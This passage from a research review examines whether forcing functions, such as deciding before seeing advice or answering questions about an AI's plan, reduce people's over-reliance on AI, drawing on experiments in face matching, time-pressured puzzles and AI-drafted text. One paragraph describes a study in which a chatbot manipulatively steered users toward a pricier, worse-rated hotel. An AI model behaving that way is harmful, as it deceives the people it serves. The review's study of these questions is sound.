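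The break-even point is very uncertain. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 16% to 25%. Each of the two overall averages also has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the true loss could be zero, and forcing functions would then be worth having at any error rate. But the same calculation for the full decision gives a gain of 0.06 and a loss of just under 0.05. That puts the break-even point at about 44%, and few people would use an AI that was wrong that often.

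The estimates also help show whether forcing functions made people more discerning or just more suspicious. When the AI was right, finding the right ingredient meant agreeing with it. With explanations, people therefore followed about 72% of right suggestions and 64% of wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. With forcing functions, they followed 67% of right suggestions and 48% of wrong ones.

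Forcing functions do seem to have made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, though people still followed nearly half of the wrong ones. Some people may have ignored the AI and worked alone, especially in the on-demand design, where they never had to look at its advice, but this does not seem to explain the wider gap. To raise accuracy on wrong suggestions from 8% to 27% in this way, people would have had to ignore the AI in about 46% of cases. Accuracy over all cases would then have been about 50%, a weighted average of the 56% that people scored with explanations and the 42% they scored alone, but it was 57%.

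### Whether people disliked the designs that helped them

After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They trusted the AI's suggestions slightly less with forcing functions than with explanations (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less inclined to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the system significantly more complex with forcing functions (2.95 against 2.64).

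On average, participants rated the forcing functions above the midpoint of the scale and significantly better than working without the AI, which they rated 3.13. The report in Communications of the ACM that participants disliked them is therefore too strong.

More surprisingly, participants rated the task no more difficult with forcing functions (2.84) than with explanations (2.86), even though forcing functions are supposed to make people think harder. Perhaps the extra thinking was too slight to notice, or people enjoyed it. The experiment recorded what people chose but didn't measure their thinking directly.

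The paper's abstract says that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The evidence for this conflict between effectiveness and liking is mainly a set of correlations:

- When the AI was wrong, people who trusted the system more, or liked it more, did worse on both measures.
- People who found the task more difficult were better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but did worse when it was right.
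- People who found the system more complex did worse when the AI was right.
- People who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong choices of ingredient. Trust had no significant correlation with following its right ones.

These correlations don't show that a design must be unpleasant to be effective. Some people may trust and follow computers more than others do, whatever the design. Participants also gave their ratings after the block, so catching the AI's mistakes may have lowered their trust in it. The direct comparison between designs is better evidence, and there the only significant drawback was that participants found forcing functions more complex.

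Even a small drawback could matter outside an experiment, where people can switch a feature off. For this reason, Buçinca and colleagues expect that systems with forcing functions may be less widely adopted.

### Need for Cognition

The researchers worried that forcing functions might mainly help people who already like to think. They measured this trait, called Need for Cognition, with four questions from a standard questionnaire, and split the participants into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half.

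The high group was better at the task in general. Combining the explanation and forcing designs, they found the right ingredient 67% of the time, against 44% for the low group. The results for cases where the AI was wrong were as follows:

| When the AI was wrong | High group, explanations | High group, forcing | Low group, explanations | Low group, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
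| Full decision correct | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

Both groups got significantly better at finding the ingredient, by similar amounts, but only the high group improved significantly on the full decision. Over-reliance on the AI's ingredient fell significantly only in the high group, although it also dropped, by 13 percentage points, in the low group. Across all the meals, forcing functions made no significant difference to either group.

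Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions helped people high in Need for Cognition more and could widen the gap between them and people low in it. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. On the simpler measure, the two groups had similar gains of 21 and 17 percentage points. The difference was clearer on the full decision, where the gains were 9 and 3 points, but almost everyone still got that decision wrong.

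The table also shows that, with explanations, people who dislike thinking accepted fewer of the AI's wrong ingredients (50%, against 77% for the high group), which contradicts the idea that they are the ones who follow a computer blindly. This did not mean the low group caught more errors, because they more often rejected the AI's wrong ingredient and then chose another wrong one (38% against 16%).

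People high in Need for Cognition benefited most from forcing functions but liked them least. They trusted forcing functions less than explanations (3.56 against 3.89), liked them less (3.44 against 3.75) and found them more complex. Among people low in Need for Cognition, ratings hardly differed between the two. The researchers suggest that this group might therefore accept, and benefit from, stricter forcing functions, but did not test any.

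Later findings on Need for Cognition are mixed. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on loan applications with various kinds of AI explanation. People high and low in Need for Cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. The study had no forcing functions, and Cau and Spano point out that earlier studies mostly found differences when people had to request an explanation or decide first. The trait may matter mainly when the interface demands some effort. However, that can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because the high group in the 2021 experiment did much better even with plain explanations.

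A follow-up, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026), suggests one way the on-demand design could affect the two groups differently. In the study, 142 people chose exercises with several kinds of AI support. People low in Need for Cognition rarely asked for advice when it was optional, whereas people high in it were more than twice as eager to see it. Someone who never clicks the button effectively has no AI, so they can't over-rely on it or benefit from it.

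### How far the results apply

The participants were anonymous online workers earning about $10 an hour, and their only stake in the result was a small bonus that most of them had no chance of winning. Nearly a fifth of those recruited had repeatedly removed ingredients that weren't on the plate. On the effort explanation, people in this position have little reason to check a suggestion, and in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues a larger bonus reduced over-reliance. A nurse or a lawyer might rely on the AI less to begin with, so a forcing function would have less over-reliance to correct. Buçinca and colleagues expect their results to generalise because experts also use mental shortcuts in critical decisions. The trials with doctors are a reason to be more cautious, since slowing doctors down often made no difference.

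Each participant used a given design for only 13 meals, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of use, when people may have learned to click through a forcing function without thinking. Because the AI was scripted, it always failed in the same way, by overlooking something anyone could see in the photograph, while many real errors are harder to spot.

In at least one other setting, requiring people to respond to a warning had no detectable added benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people chatted with an AI that steered them towards particular choices, such as a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings. Without any warning, people followed 72% of these recommendations. A warning during the conversation reduced this to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63%, which was not significantly different from either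 of the other figures. With only about 30 people per group, the result doesn't show that the written reply did harm. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing functions failed to protect people from a biased AI when they made decisions about mental health emergencies.

Buçinca and colleagues proposed using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The break-even calculation supports this, because an AI that is wrong 10% of the time overall may be wrong 40% of the time when it is least confident, and an interruption could be worthwhile only in those cases.

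The 2026 follow-up tested a broader version of this idea by using the recorded decisions to train software that chose among four kinds of support for each case, including advice on demand and an explanation without a recommendation. The choice depended on how certain the AI was and on the user's Need for Cognition. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those whose support was tuned for accuracy made more accurate decisions than those who got the same kind of support every time.

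## Later experiments on when AI advice is shown

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested their forcing functions on a single task, with an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Later researchers have tried other tasks and more accurate AI, mostly testing one design at a time. In these studies too, the AI gives one answer per case, so it is clear whether its advice was right.

### Matching faces with a mostly reliable AI

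*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments. Participants, recruited online in Germany, looked at pairs of photographs of men's faces and decided whether each pair showed the same person. The AI advice came from a real face-recognition program, which was correct for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

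An error rate of 7.5% is well below the break-even point of about 21% estimated from the 2021 results, so one might expect forcing functions to do more harm than good here.

In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces. The AI's verdict appeared beside the faces for half of the pairs, and for the other half only if the participant pressed a key, which people did 27% of the time. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 7% lower on demand, but this difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 18% lower to 5% higher). When the AI was right, people did slightly but significantly worse on demand, because they often went without helpful advice. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better, but not significantly. The AI's verdict was wrong for only 12 of the 160 pairs, so the experiment provides the least evidence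 about the cases that matter for over-reliance.

People followed the advice more when they had asked for it than when it was there from the start. They probably asked when they couldn't decide and so had little basis for overruling the advice, which means the difference doesn't show that asking makes people more trusting. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, average accuracy was lowest where people had asked for advice and highest where they could have asked but didn't. The on-demand design protected people only when they didn't look at the wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues had hoped that people would take more interest in advice they had requested, but if they did, it didn't make them more critical.

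In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict. A similarity score, a percentage that counted as a match above 60%, appeared either automatically or on request. People requested it for 20% of the wrong verdicts and 12% of the right ones, so they had some sense of which verdicts were doubtful. They followed the AI less after requesting the score.

The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in over-reliance, but the detailed results are weaker. When the verdict was wrong, people who requested the score were the most accurate on average, but the difference was not significant. When the verdict was right, they were significantly less accurate. Kokje and colleagues think that people asked for the score when they already distrusted the verdict, and that a number alone gave them no reason to change their minds. The paper contrasts this with a 2024 study by Papenkordt, in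 which people who asked for an explanation when classifying objects followed the AI more.

### Advice only after a disagreement

The third experiment came closer to the decide-first design. Its 86 participants judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the verdict beside the faces, and 40 in which they answered first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. They did better with either kind of advice than with none, and their overall performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

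Kokje and colleagues break the decisions down finely enough to work out how often people ended up agreeing with the AI:

| | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 89% | 26% | 88% |
| Verdict beside the faces | 94% | 28% | 92% |
| Final answers, verdict shown only after a disagreement | 96% | 38% | 93% |

Kokje and colleagues report that people followed advice less when it came after they had disagreed with the AI, even when the advice was right. This result covers only advice that people saw, which makes the comparison uneven. In the disagreement design, everyone who saw a verdict had just reached the opposite answer, whereas many of those who "followed" a verdict shown beside the faces would have given that answer anyway. Over all the pairs of faces, as the researchers acknowledge, people agreed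 with the AI more often in the disagreement design.

When the AI contradicted them, people switched to its answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong, so they were fairly good at telling good advice from bad. But on the pairs that the AI got wrong, they finished with 62% correct answers, significantly fewer than the 72% they got when its verdict was shown beside the faces.

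Kokje and colleagues attribute this to shared mistakes. On a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people made the same mistake on their own, so no contradiction prompted them to look again. However, people would presumably have made most of those mistakes with the verdict beside the faces too. The rest of the gap seems to come from people who had the right answer and gave it up, which happened on 12% of the AI's wrong verdicts. With only two possible answers, a wrong verdict contradicts only people who are right, so when the AI is wrong, the design can only lead people to give up correct answers. The size of this effect is uncertain because only nine pairs in the experiment had wrong verdicts.

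There was also little over-reliance to correct here. Judging by people's first answers, seeing wrong advice from the start cut accuracy from about 74% to 72%, compared with a drop from 49% to 8% in the 2021 experiment.

Kokje and colleagues recommend delaying advice where mistakes are dangerous, as at passport control, and showing it immediately where saving time matters more. They also say that under-reliance is the bigger worry when an AI is far more accurate than people, as it tends to be in face matching. Passport control involves face matching, so the two points conflict there. Choosing between them requires deciding how much worse it is to let an impostor through than to delay an honest traveller.

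### Working against the clock

Researchers were already varying when advice was shown before 2021. Green and Chen studied a decide-first design in 2019, and Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, say it led to more accurate decisions than showing the advice at the start. Kokje and colleagues cite Park and colleagues' 2019 work on a slow algorithm to support the idea that a delay gives people a chance to form their own view.

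In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues studied specialists reading clinical images and found that they spent no longer on the task when they decided before seeing the AI's advice. But Swaroop and colleagues warn, based on that study, that experts who have already put work into an answer may pay less attention to the recommendation that follows, even when it is right.

Swaroop and colleagues studied how people use AI advice when they are in a hurry, as in an emergency department. Their participants, online workers in the United States, prescribed medicines to fictional aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. One medicine was best, and another could be acceptable but treat fewer symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers defined over-reliance as giving the AI's answer when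 it was not the best one.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on these puzzles for 20 minutes. About half of them saw two countdowns, one for the session and one for the recommended maximum of a minute per alien. In the table, the best medicine scores 100 and an acceptable one scores 50.

| | Over-reliance | Average score | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice at the start | 41% | 77 | 76 |
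| No timers, decide first | 36% | 79 | 79 |
| Timers, advice at the start | 59% | 74 | 41 |
| Timers, decide first | 44% | 76 | 55 |

Time pressure from timers raised over-reliance on advice shown at the start from 41% to 59%. Deciding before seeing the advice prevented most of that increase, a significant reduction, but people took a third longer on each puzzle and did not score significantly better. Without timers, deciding first made no significant difference on any measure.

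This fits the explanation based on effort. Accepting a recommendation saves effort, which matters more when time is short, and having to answer first removes that saving. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the design had so little effect without timers because unfamiliar logic puzzles may make everyone think slowly anyway, leaving no habit of quick thinking to interrupt.

The other experiment, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off in five-minute blocks. Once people had worked with a timer, they kept working at about the same pace without it. Experiments on people who have never been rushed may therefore poorly predict how busy staff use the same software, even when those staff have time to spare.

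Time pressure on the second decision may have a different effect. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Cao and colleagues in which people who decided first, and then had less time to reconsider, usually relied on the AI less. They may simply have kept their first answers.

Some participants got a random mixture of no advice, advice at the start and advice after deciding. Without time pressure, they over-relied on advice shown at the start more than people who always got it then. Researchers call this a scarcity effect. This effect complicates the proposal to interrupt people only in doubtful cases, because people may rely more on advice they get only some of the time. It did not appear under time pressure, when over-reliance was already high.

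### People who habitually over-rely

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants in half by how much they over-relied on the AI. Most people stayed in the same half from the first ten minutes to the last ten. The half that over-relied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other half generally did not beat the AI.

In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, deciding before seeing the AI's advice raised over-reliers' scores from 55 to 70. The other participants scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice at the start. If this result holds up, imposing a forcing function on everyone wastes the time of people who already check the advice.

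To act on this, the software has to identify who over-relies. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested for over-reliance with deliberately wrong recommendations, which they call probe questions. In an experiment with 147 people, two probes were enough to place a participant in the correct half for over-reliance 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding personality scores or response times did not improve the accuracy. Some of that accuracy may be due to timing, since the probes came from the same ten minutes as the over-reliance they predicted.

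A second experiment, with 526 people, used two probes to choose the kind of support each participant got afterwards. Over-reliers saw advice at the start when the AI was certain and no advice when it was uncertain. They scored 3 points above the AI's own accuracy with this support and 3 points below it when they always saw advice at the start, a significant difference. Across all participants, though, tailoring the support brought no significant improvement.

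The over-reliers' gain also depends on the researchers treating the AI as uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong, which meant the software could withhold bad advice from them. Real systems are sometimes confidently wrong, and the tailored design would then show the bad advice to the people most likely to take it.

Over-reliers said they put in less effort and felt they had less choice about doing the task. They scored significantly lower on Need for Cognition in the first experiment but not in the second, where they scored lower on a measure of willingness to consider other opinions. Earlier work had found only weak links between personality and over-reliance, which Swaroop and colleagues suspect depends on the task and the day as much as on the person.

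The exploratory results suggest that early experience also matters. Among people who were not over-reliers, those who kept getting a random mixture of designs followed 18% of wrong recommendations in the second half of the session. Those who moved early to tailored support, which for them mostly meant seeing the advice at the start of a task, followed 41%. Perhaps having to work alone some of the time taught people to check the AI's answers.

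Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) studied laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. People's trust at the start of an interaction strongly predicted whether they relied on the AI, and adding forced pauses based on their trust reduced over-reliance. Harvard's engineering school reports that in many cases the adaptive software from the 2026 follow-up by Buçinca's group helped people beat both the AI alone and people working alone.

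### Learning whether the advice was right

Participants in these experiments on faces and aliens mostly weren't told whether their answers were correct. A pause may encourage them to check a recommendation, but they can't learn from the pause alone which recommendations need checking.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that studies that give people little chance to learn have made them look worse at working with AI than they are. They re-examined 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people with AI advice did worse, on average, than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the 74 gave participants the correct answer after each case.

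Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, but the 95% credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

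None of the 74 studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so those with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded, and the pattern remained. But only 24 of the 370 results came from studies with both explanations and feedback. The analysis also measures performance, not over-reliance, and provides no direct evidence about forcing functions.

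Feedback can also make people less cautious. In earlier face-matching research that Kokje and colleagues describe, people who learned after each pair whether they had been right relied on the AI more after it had repeatedly been correct. This is sensible if the AI is usually correct, but it does not help people notice when the AI is wrong.

Asking for help too often may interfere with learning even when the help is always correct. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had 132 people put six objects in order from a set of clues. In the middle part of the session, some could ask an AI to reveal the position of one or three objects, for a small point deduction. The AI was always right, and everyone saw the solution after each puzzle.

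When the AI was removed, people who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly, compared with 5.0 for people of similar initial ability who had never used it. They also took longer, at 116 seconds per puzzle compared with 78. People who had asked less often did about as well as non-users of similar initial ability. There were only 24 heavy users, and because they chose how often to ask for help, they may also have differed in motivation. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an on-demand button preserves people's own skills, and those who use it most may become the least able to catch a mistake.

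### Better judgement or just less acceptance

In their review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2026) conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or stop people deferring to it. They see more promise in getting users to verify the advice, because more effort at verifying has made people less complacent about wrong recommendations.

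One way to require that effort is to show only part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies in which people got a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. Unlike a delay, a partial explanation gives people something to check and a reason to work out the rest.

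Changing only the timing of the advice has been less successful. Compared with showing advice at the start, it made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the 2021 experiment, in any of the three face-matching experiments, or in either of the 2023 experiments with aliens. The decide-first study by Green and Chen is an exception. The most consistent finding is that there is no large overall gain, which held for AI systems that were wrong 7.5% to 25% of the time and for one that missed the best answer 40% of the time.

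The reduction in over-reliance is less consistent. It was clear in 2021 and under time pressure in 2023, but not among people who solved the puzzles without time pressure. In the first face-matching experiment, people given optional advice did worse when the AI was right and seemed to do better when it was wrong, as would happen if they had simply used the advice less. Showing verdicts only after a disagreement instead increased agreement with both right and wrong verdicts.

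The evidence that forcing functions help people tell right advice from wrong still comes mainly from the 2021 experiment. The face-matching experiments did not reproduce that improvement, and the 2023 experiments did not report separately how often people followed the AI's best recommendations. There is therefore stronger evidence that forcing functions make people accept AI advice less often than that they help people judge it, and even the drop in acceptance depends on the design and on how rushed people are.

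## Experiments with AI-written text

In the experiments described so far, people got one answer per case and either accepted it or didn't. Translations are texts, like the letters, summaries and reports that people now get from chatbots. Researchers have only recently started to test forcing functions on such text, and the results are harder to interpret than those from experiments with single answers.

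### How checking a text differs from checking an answer

If an AI system gets 1% of its sentences wrong, each independently of the others, a 20-sentence letter has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a 100-sentence report has a 63% chance. In the net-effect formula, e is therefore much higher for a whole text than for a single sentence, which favours a forcing function. But g is probably lower, because a reader who stops to think still has to find one bad sentence among 19 good ones in the letter.

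Some errors are omissions. If a meeting summary leaves out what people agreed to do next, everything in it may still be true. Readers can't catch the omission without going back to the minutes, however carefully they read the summary.

A writing task also has no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same meeting may share hardly any phrases, so researchers can't score them against an answer key. They have to plant a mistake and see who notices it, or have raters judge the finished text against a list of criteria.

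People also edit texts instead of accepting or rejecting them whole. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had company staff answer questions for the human resources department with the help of AI drafts. For a question about booking a hotel for a personal trip, the AI's draft wrongly allowed the company credit card. One participant kept that sentence and added the correct rule, to use a personal card, so the final answer contradicted itself. The usual definitions of over-reliance don't allow for a person who accepts a wrong output and also knows the right one.

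It is even hard to tell whether someone has used the AI's text. The software in this study recorded clicks on a copy button, and raters separately judged whether each final answer drew on the draft. The raters thought 142 answers did, but for 45 of those, the participant had never clicked the button.

### Writing or reading first

Ashktorab and colleagues adapted the decide-first design from the 2021 experiment to text. Their 34 participants worked for the same multinational company as most of the researchers, about a quarter of them in human resources. Each participant answered eight questions while viewing a company document (555 words on average) and an AI draft. Four of the drafts were sound, and the other four seemed relevant but had no basis in the document. The instructions warned participants that the AI might be wrong and told them to check the document.

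Each participant had one of three aids, which appeared for half of the questions:

- **Write first:** they wrote their own answer before seeing the AI's draft, and could then keep it, switch or combine the two.
- **Read first:** they saw the document before the rest of the task.
- **Highlighting:** coloured shading marked the passages in the document that were most similar to the draft.

The researchers call all three forcing functions, though nobody had to do anything with the highlighting.

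Raters used six yes/no questions to score the final answers for faithfulness to the document, accuracy and completeness. The average score was 5.8 when the draft was sound and 4.3 when it was invented. None of the three aids significantly narrowed that gap. Having an aid didn't significantly improve the answers overall either (p = 0.08), although the paper's introduction lists this as an improvement.

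There was little over-reliance to correct. People used some of the AI's text in 92% of their answers when the draft was sound and in 13% when it was invented. People in the 2021 experiment followed wrong advice far more often. The invented drafts may have been fairly easy to spot, because the document was short and on the screen, and the drafts came from a language model much weaker than today's.

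Copying invented text can't account for most of the drop in quality. Even if every answer that used invented text had scored zero, the average would have fallen by only about 0.75 points, roughly half the actual drop. The rest may come from having to write an answer without a usable draft, or from the questions. The same four questions always came with invented drafts, and the correct reply to one of them was that the writer didn't know.

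Writing first didn't protect everyone. One participant initially replied that they did not have the information. After seeing the AI's draft, they sent the customer a reworded version of its invented advice about signing up for benefits with a new employer. In the face-matching experiments, too, some people gave up a correct answer once the AI contradicted them.

Writing an answer also takes much more effort than choosing one from a list. One participant remarked that editing someone else's work is always easier than starting from scratch. When people in the write-first group were allowed to skip that step, they used the AI's text in 61% of their answers, against 42% for the highlighting group when it had no highlighting. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that people were making up for the extra effort they had put in elsewhere. If so, forcing people to think about some texts could make them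 think less about others. However, the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, and each had only about 11 people.

### Changing how the advice is written

Another approach is to let people decide first and then alter the advice itself. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 online workers in the United States and analysed the answers of 397. Each person answered two logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had everyone answer first because they think online workers who see the advice straight away have little reason to engage with the task, and that this exaggerates over-reliance.

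The advice was a recommended answer with a written argument for it. These tasks are halfway between checking an answer and checking a text, since there is an argument to read but still only one correct answer. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time. It came in four versions:

- **Plain:** the recommendation and the argument.
- **Disclaimer:** the same text, followed by a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
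- **Highlighting:** the same text, with red and pink marking the words the model was least sure of.
- **Hidden answer:** an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so that people had to work out what the AI was recommending.

The researchers looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. They divided how often people followed right advice by how often people followed wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people can't tell the two apart, and a higher ratio means they can to some extent.

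On the logic questions, highlighting and hidden answers made people significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. People also seemed to follow right advice less, though not significantly, and the ratio didn't significantly improve. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio on these questions, and nothing improved it on the jars. There, hidden answers led people to stick more to their own estimates, but by the broadest measure of reliance this included ignoring good advice. Hidden answers also took people significantly longer to process.

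Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions on either task. On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time on their own and 46% after the AI's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer every time either they or the AI had it. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one.

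Oddly, a one-line warning did better than two more elaborate designs. Perhaps this is because everyone had already committed to an answer, so a reminder to verify gave them a specific task, comparing the AI's argument with their own. The result could also be due to chance, since it was one significant result among several comparisons and didn't appear in the other task. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed disclaimer over time, and their participants saw it only four times.

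It is easier to explain why the highlighting failed. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The software marked words in pink if the model had given them a probability below about 61%, and in red if it was below about 37%. But a wrong word can have a high probability, and a correct word can have a low one because several synonyms would do. The colours therefore often drew attention to words that contained no error.

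### Questions about the AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on longer pieces of writing. In an online experiment, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed AI work on five office tasks. For each task, the AI produced a step-by-step plan and a draft that followed it. In three of the tasks, the researchers planted a mistake in the plan, and the mistake carried over into the draft.

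One of these tasks was a report on user reviews of a note-taking app. Many reviewers complained that the app failed to sync or lost their reminders. But the fifth of the plan's six steps was to "emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements", and the resulting 521-word draft described the app as one that people loved. In another task, a summary of council minutes for a mayor, the plan left out the follow-up actions that the instructions required. In the third task, a short news summary, the plan contained irrelevant steps.

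Participants saw the plan and the draft, rated how ready the work was to use, and then got one of four treatments:

- **Assumptions:** they opened at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed there, by choosing from two suggestions or writing their own.
- **What if:** they picked the most critical step and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they did the assumptions exercise and then the "what if" exercise.
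- **Neither:** they clicked a button to proceed.

Afterwards they rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when someone writing feedback accepted a draft that contained a planted mistake.

Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the "what if" prompt. This difference was significant, and its reported effect size (a Cramér's V of 0.19) corresponds to a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. No other difference in over-reliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions prompt and no prompt. The paper still concludes that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively.

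A second analysis covered all five tasks, so it also counted people who found fault with a sound draft. It adjusted for differences between the tasks and between the participants:

| Prompt | Participants | Estimated share of wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% |
| Both | 59 | 42% |
| Neither | 60 | 52% |
| What if | 50 | 58% |

The paper labels these figures as accuracy, which would make the assumptions group the worst of the four. However, it interprets them as error rates, and only that reading fits its other results. If they are error rates, the analysis suggests that the assumptions prompt reduced mistakes compared with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But the paper also gives a pairwise comparison of the same two groups that is far from significant (p = 0.33). Correcting for multiple comparisons would not normally raise a p-value by that much. The safest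 conclusion is that asking about assumptions works better than asking "what if", and may work better than asking nothing.

Doing both exercises had no detectable benefit over doing only the first. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that combining prompts divides people's attention too much.

The overall mental load of the tasks was about the same in all four groups. People found the assumptions prompt significantly less demanding than the two prompts together, but not significantly less demanding than the "what if" prompt.

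Ghosh and colleagues also say that users found the "what if" prompt more helpful even though it worked less well, but the users' ratings don't really support this. People rated the two prompts together as significantly more helpful than either one alone. Ratings for the two single prompts did not differ significantly. In separate interviews, 12 people tried each single prompt and the version without one. Six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred "what if". The mismatch between what people liked and what worked was in the combination, not the "what if" prompt. Doctors also liked the SLOW checklist, though it didn't improve their diagnoses.

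### Partial explanations

One of de Jong and colleagues' 2025 experiments with partial explanations used spelling and grammar corrections. Partial explanations led to less over-reliance than no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further. This fits poorly with the idea behind the design, that people over-rely because they don't think. If that were the reason, partial explanations should work best, since they leave the most thinking to the reader.

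The result makes more sense if people over-rely on AI because checking takes effort. A full explanation gives them more to check the suggestion against. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations often fail because they don't make checking easy enough. Explanations of grammar can easily do this. For example, someone told that a verb should be plural because its subject is "the results" can check this by looking at the sentence. Full explanations failed badly in the 2021 experiment, where people had to notice that an ingredient was missing from the AI's list.

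Ability also mattered. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) summarises the findings this way: people engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason the problem out, and otherwise relied on the AI. This is a serious limitation for a forcing function, because the people who can't work out the answer most need protection from a wrong suggestion, yet they don't engage with the explanations.

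### Starting thought or showing where to look

A prompt could help with a text by getting people to think at all, or by directing them to the part that needs checking. Except for the disclaimer on the logic questions, the designs that only got people to think had disappointing results. Neither writing first nor reading first made a clear difference to the human resources answers. Hidden answers made people more reluctant to follow the AI but didn't clearly make them better at judging it, and the "what if" prompt did no better than a button.

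The assumptions prompt got people thinking, but it could also largely reveal what was wrong with a draft. At the faulty step in the report on app reviews, the first suggested assumption was that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence "and that is most important", and the second was that a balanced view is more persuasive. The "what if" questions, by contrast, had the same wording for every task.

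The prompt didn't lead everyone straight to the mistake, though, because people had to open only one step and could choose a sound one. On average, they opened several. GPT-4o had written questions for every step, sound or faulty, so the software didn't have to locate the mistake. That is encouraging, because a system that could reliably locate its own mistakes could correct them instead.

The interviews suggest that it helped because both prompts sent people back to steps of the plan they had skipped and source material they had barely read. One participant, who had skimmed the draft of the app report and didn't know where to begin, looked for assumptions and found a step where the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source. Another said the prompt "guided me on what path to take".

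Ghosh and colleagues' data could help settle whether the prompt worked by showing people where to look or by getting them to think. If it showed them where to look, it should have helped more with the app report than with the council summary, where the mistake was a missing step that no question could point to directly. If it got them to think, it should have helped with both. This comparison has not yet been made, because the paper reports over-reliance for each prompt only across all tasks combined.

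I can only guess here, but the other experiments suggest that showing people where to look is the more useful ingredient, provided that it points them to the right places. Bo and colleagues' highlighting marked uncertain words instead of doubtful claims. In Ashktorab and colleagues' human resources study, one participant complained that the shading nearly always missed the part of the document that contained the answer. The shading was based on similarity to the AI's draft, so an invented draft could lead people to a passage that merely sounded like it.

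All of this evidence comes from single sessions, so it can't show whether the prompts would lose their effect with repeated use, as de Jong warns they may. Questions written afresh for each text might stay effective longer than a fixed disclaimer, but these experiments were too short to test this.

Pointing people to a doubtful passage also helps only if they can judge it. Everyone in these experiments could read the app reviews, council minutes and company documents, so they could compare the AI's text with its source.

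## How people judge translations from a language they do not know

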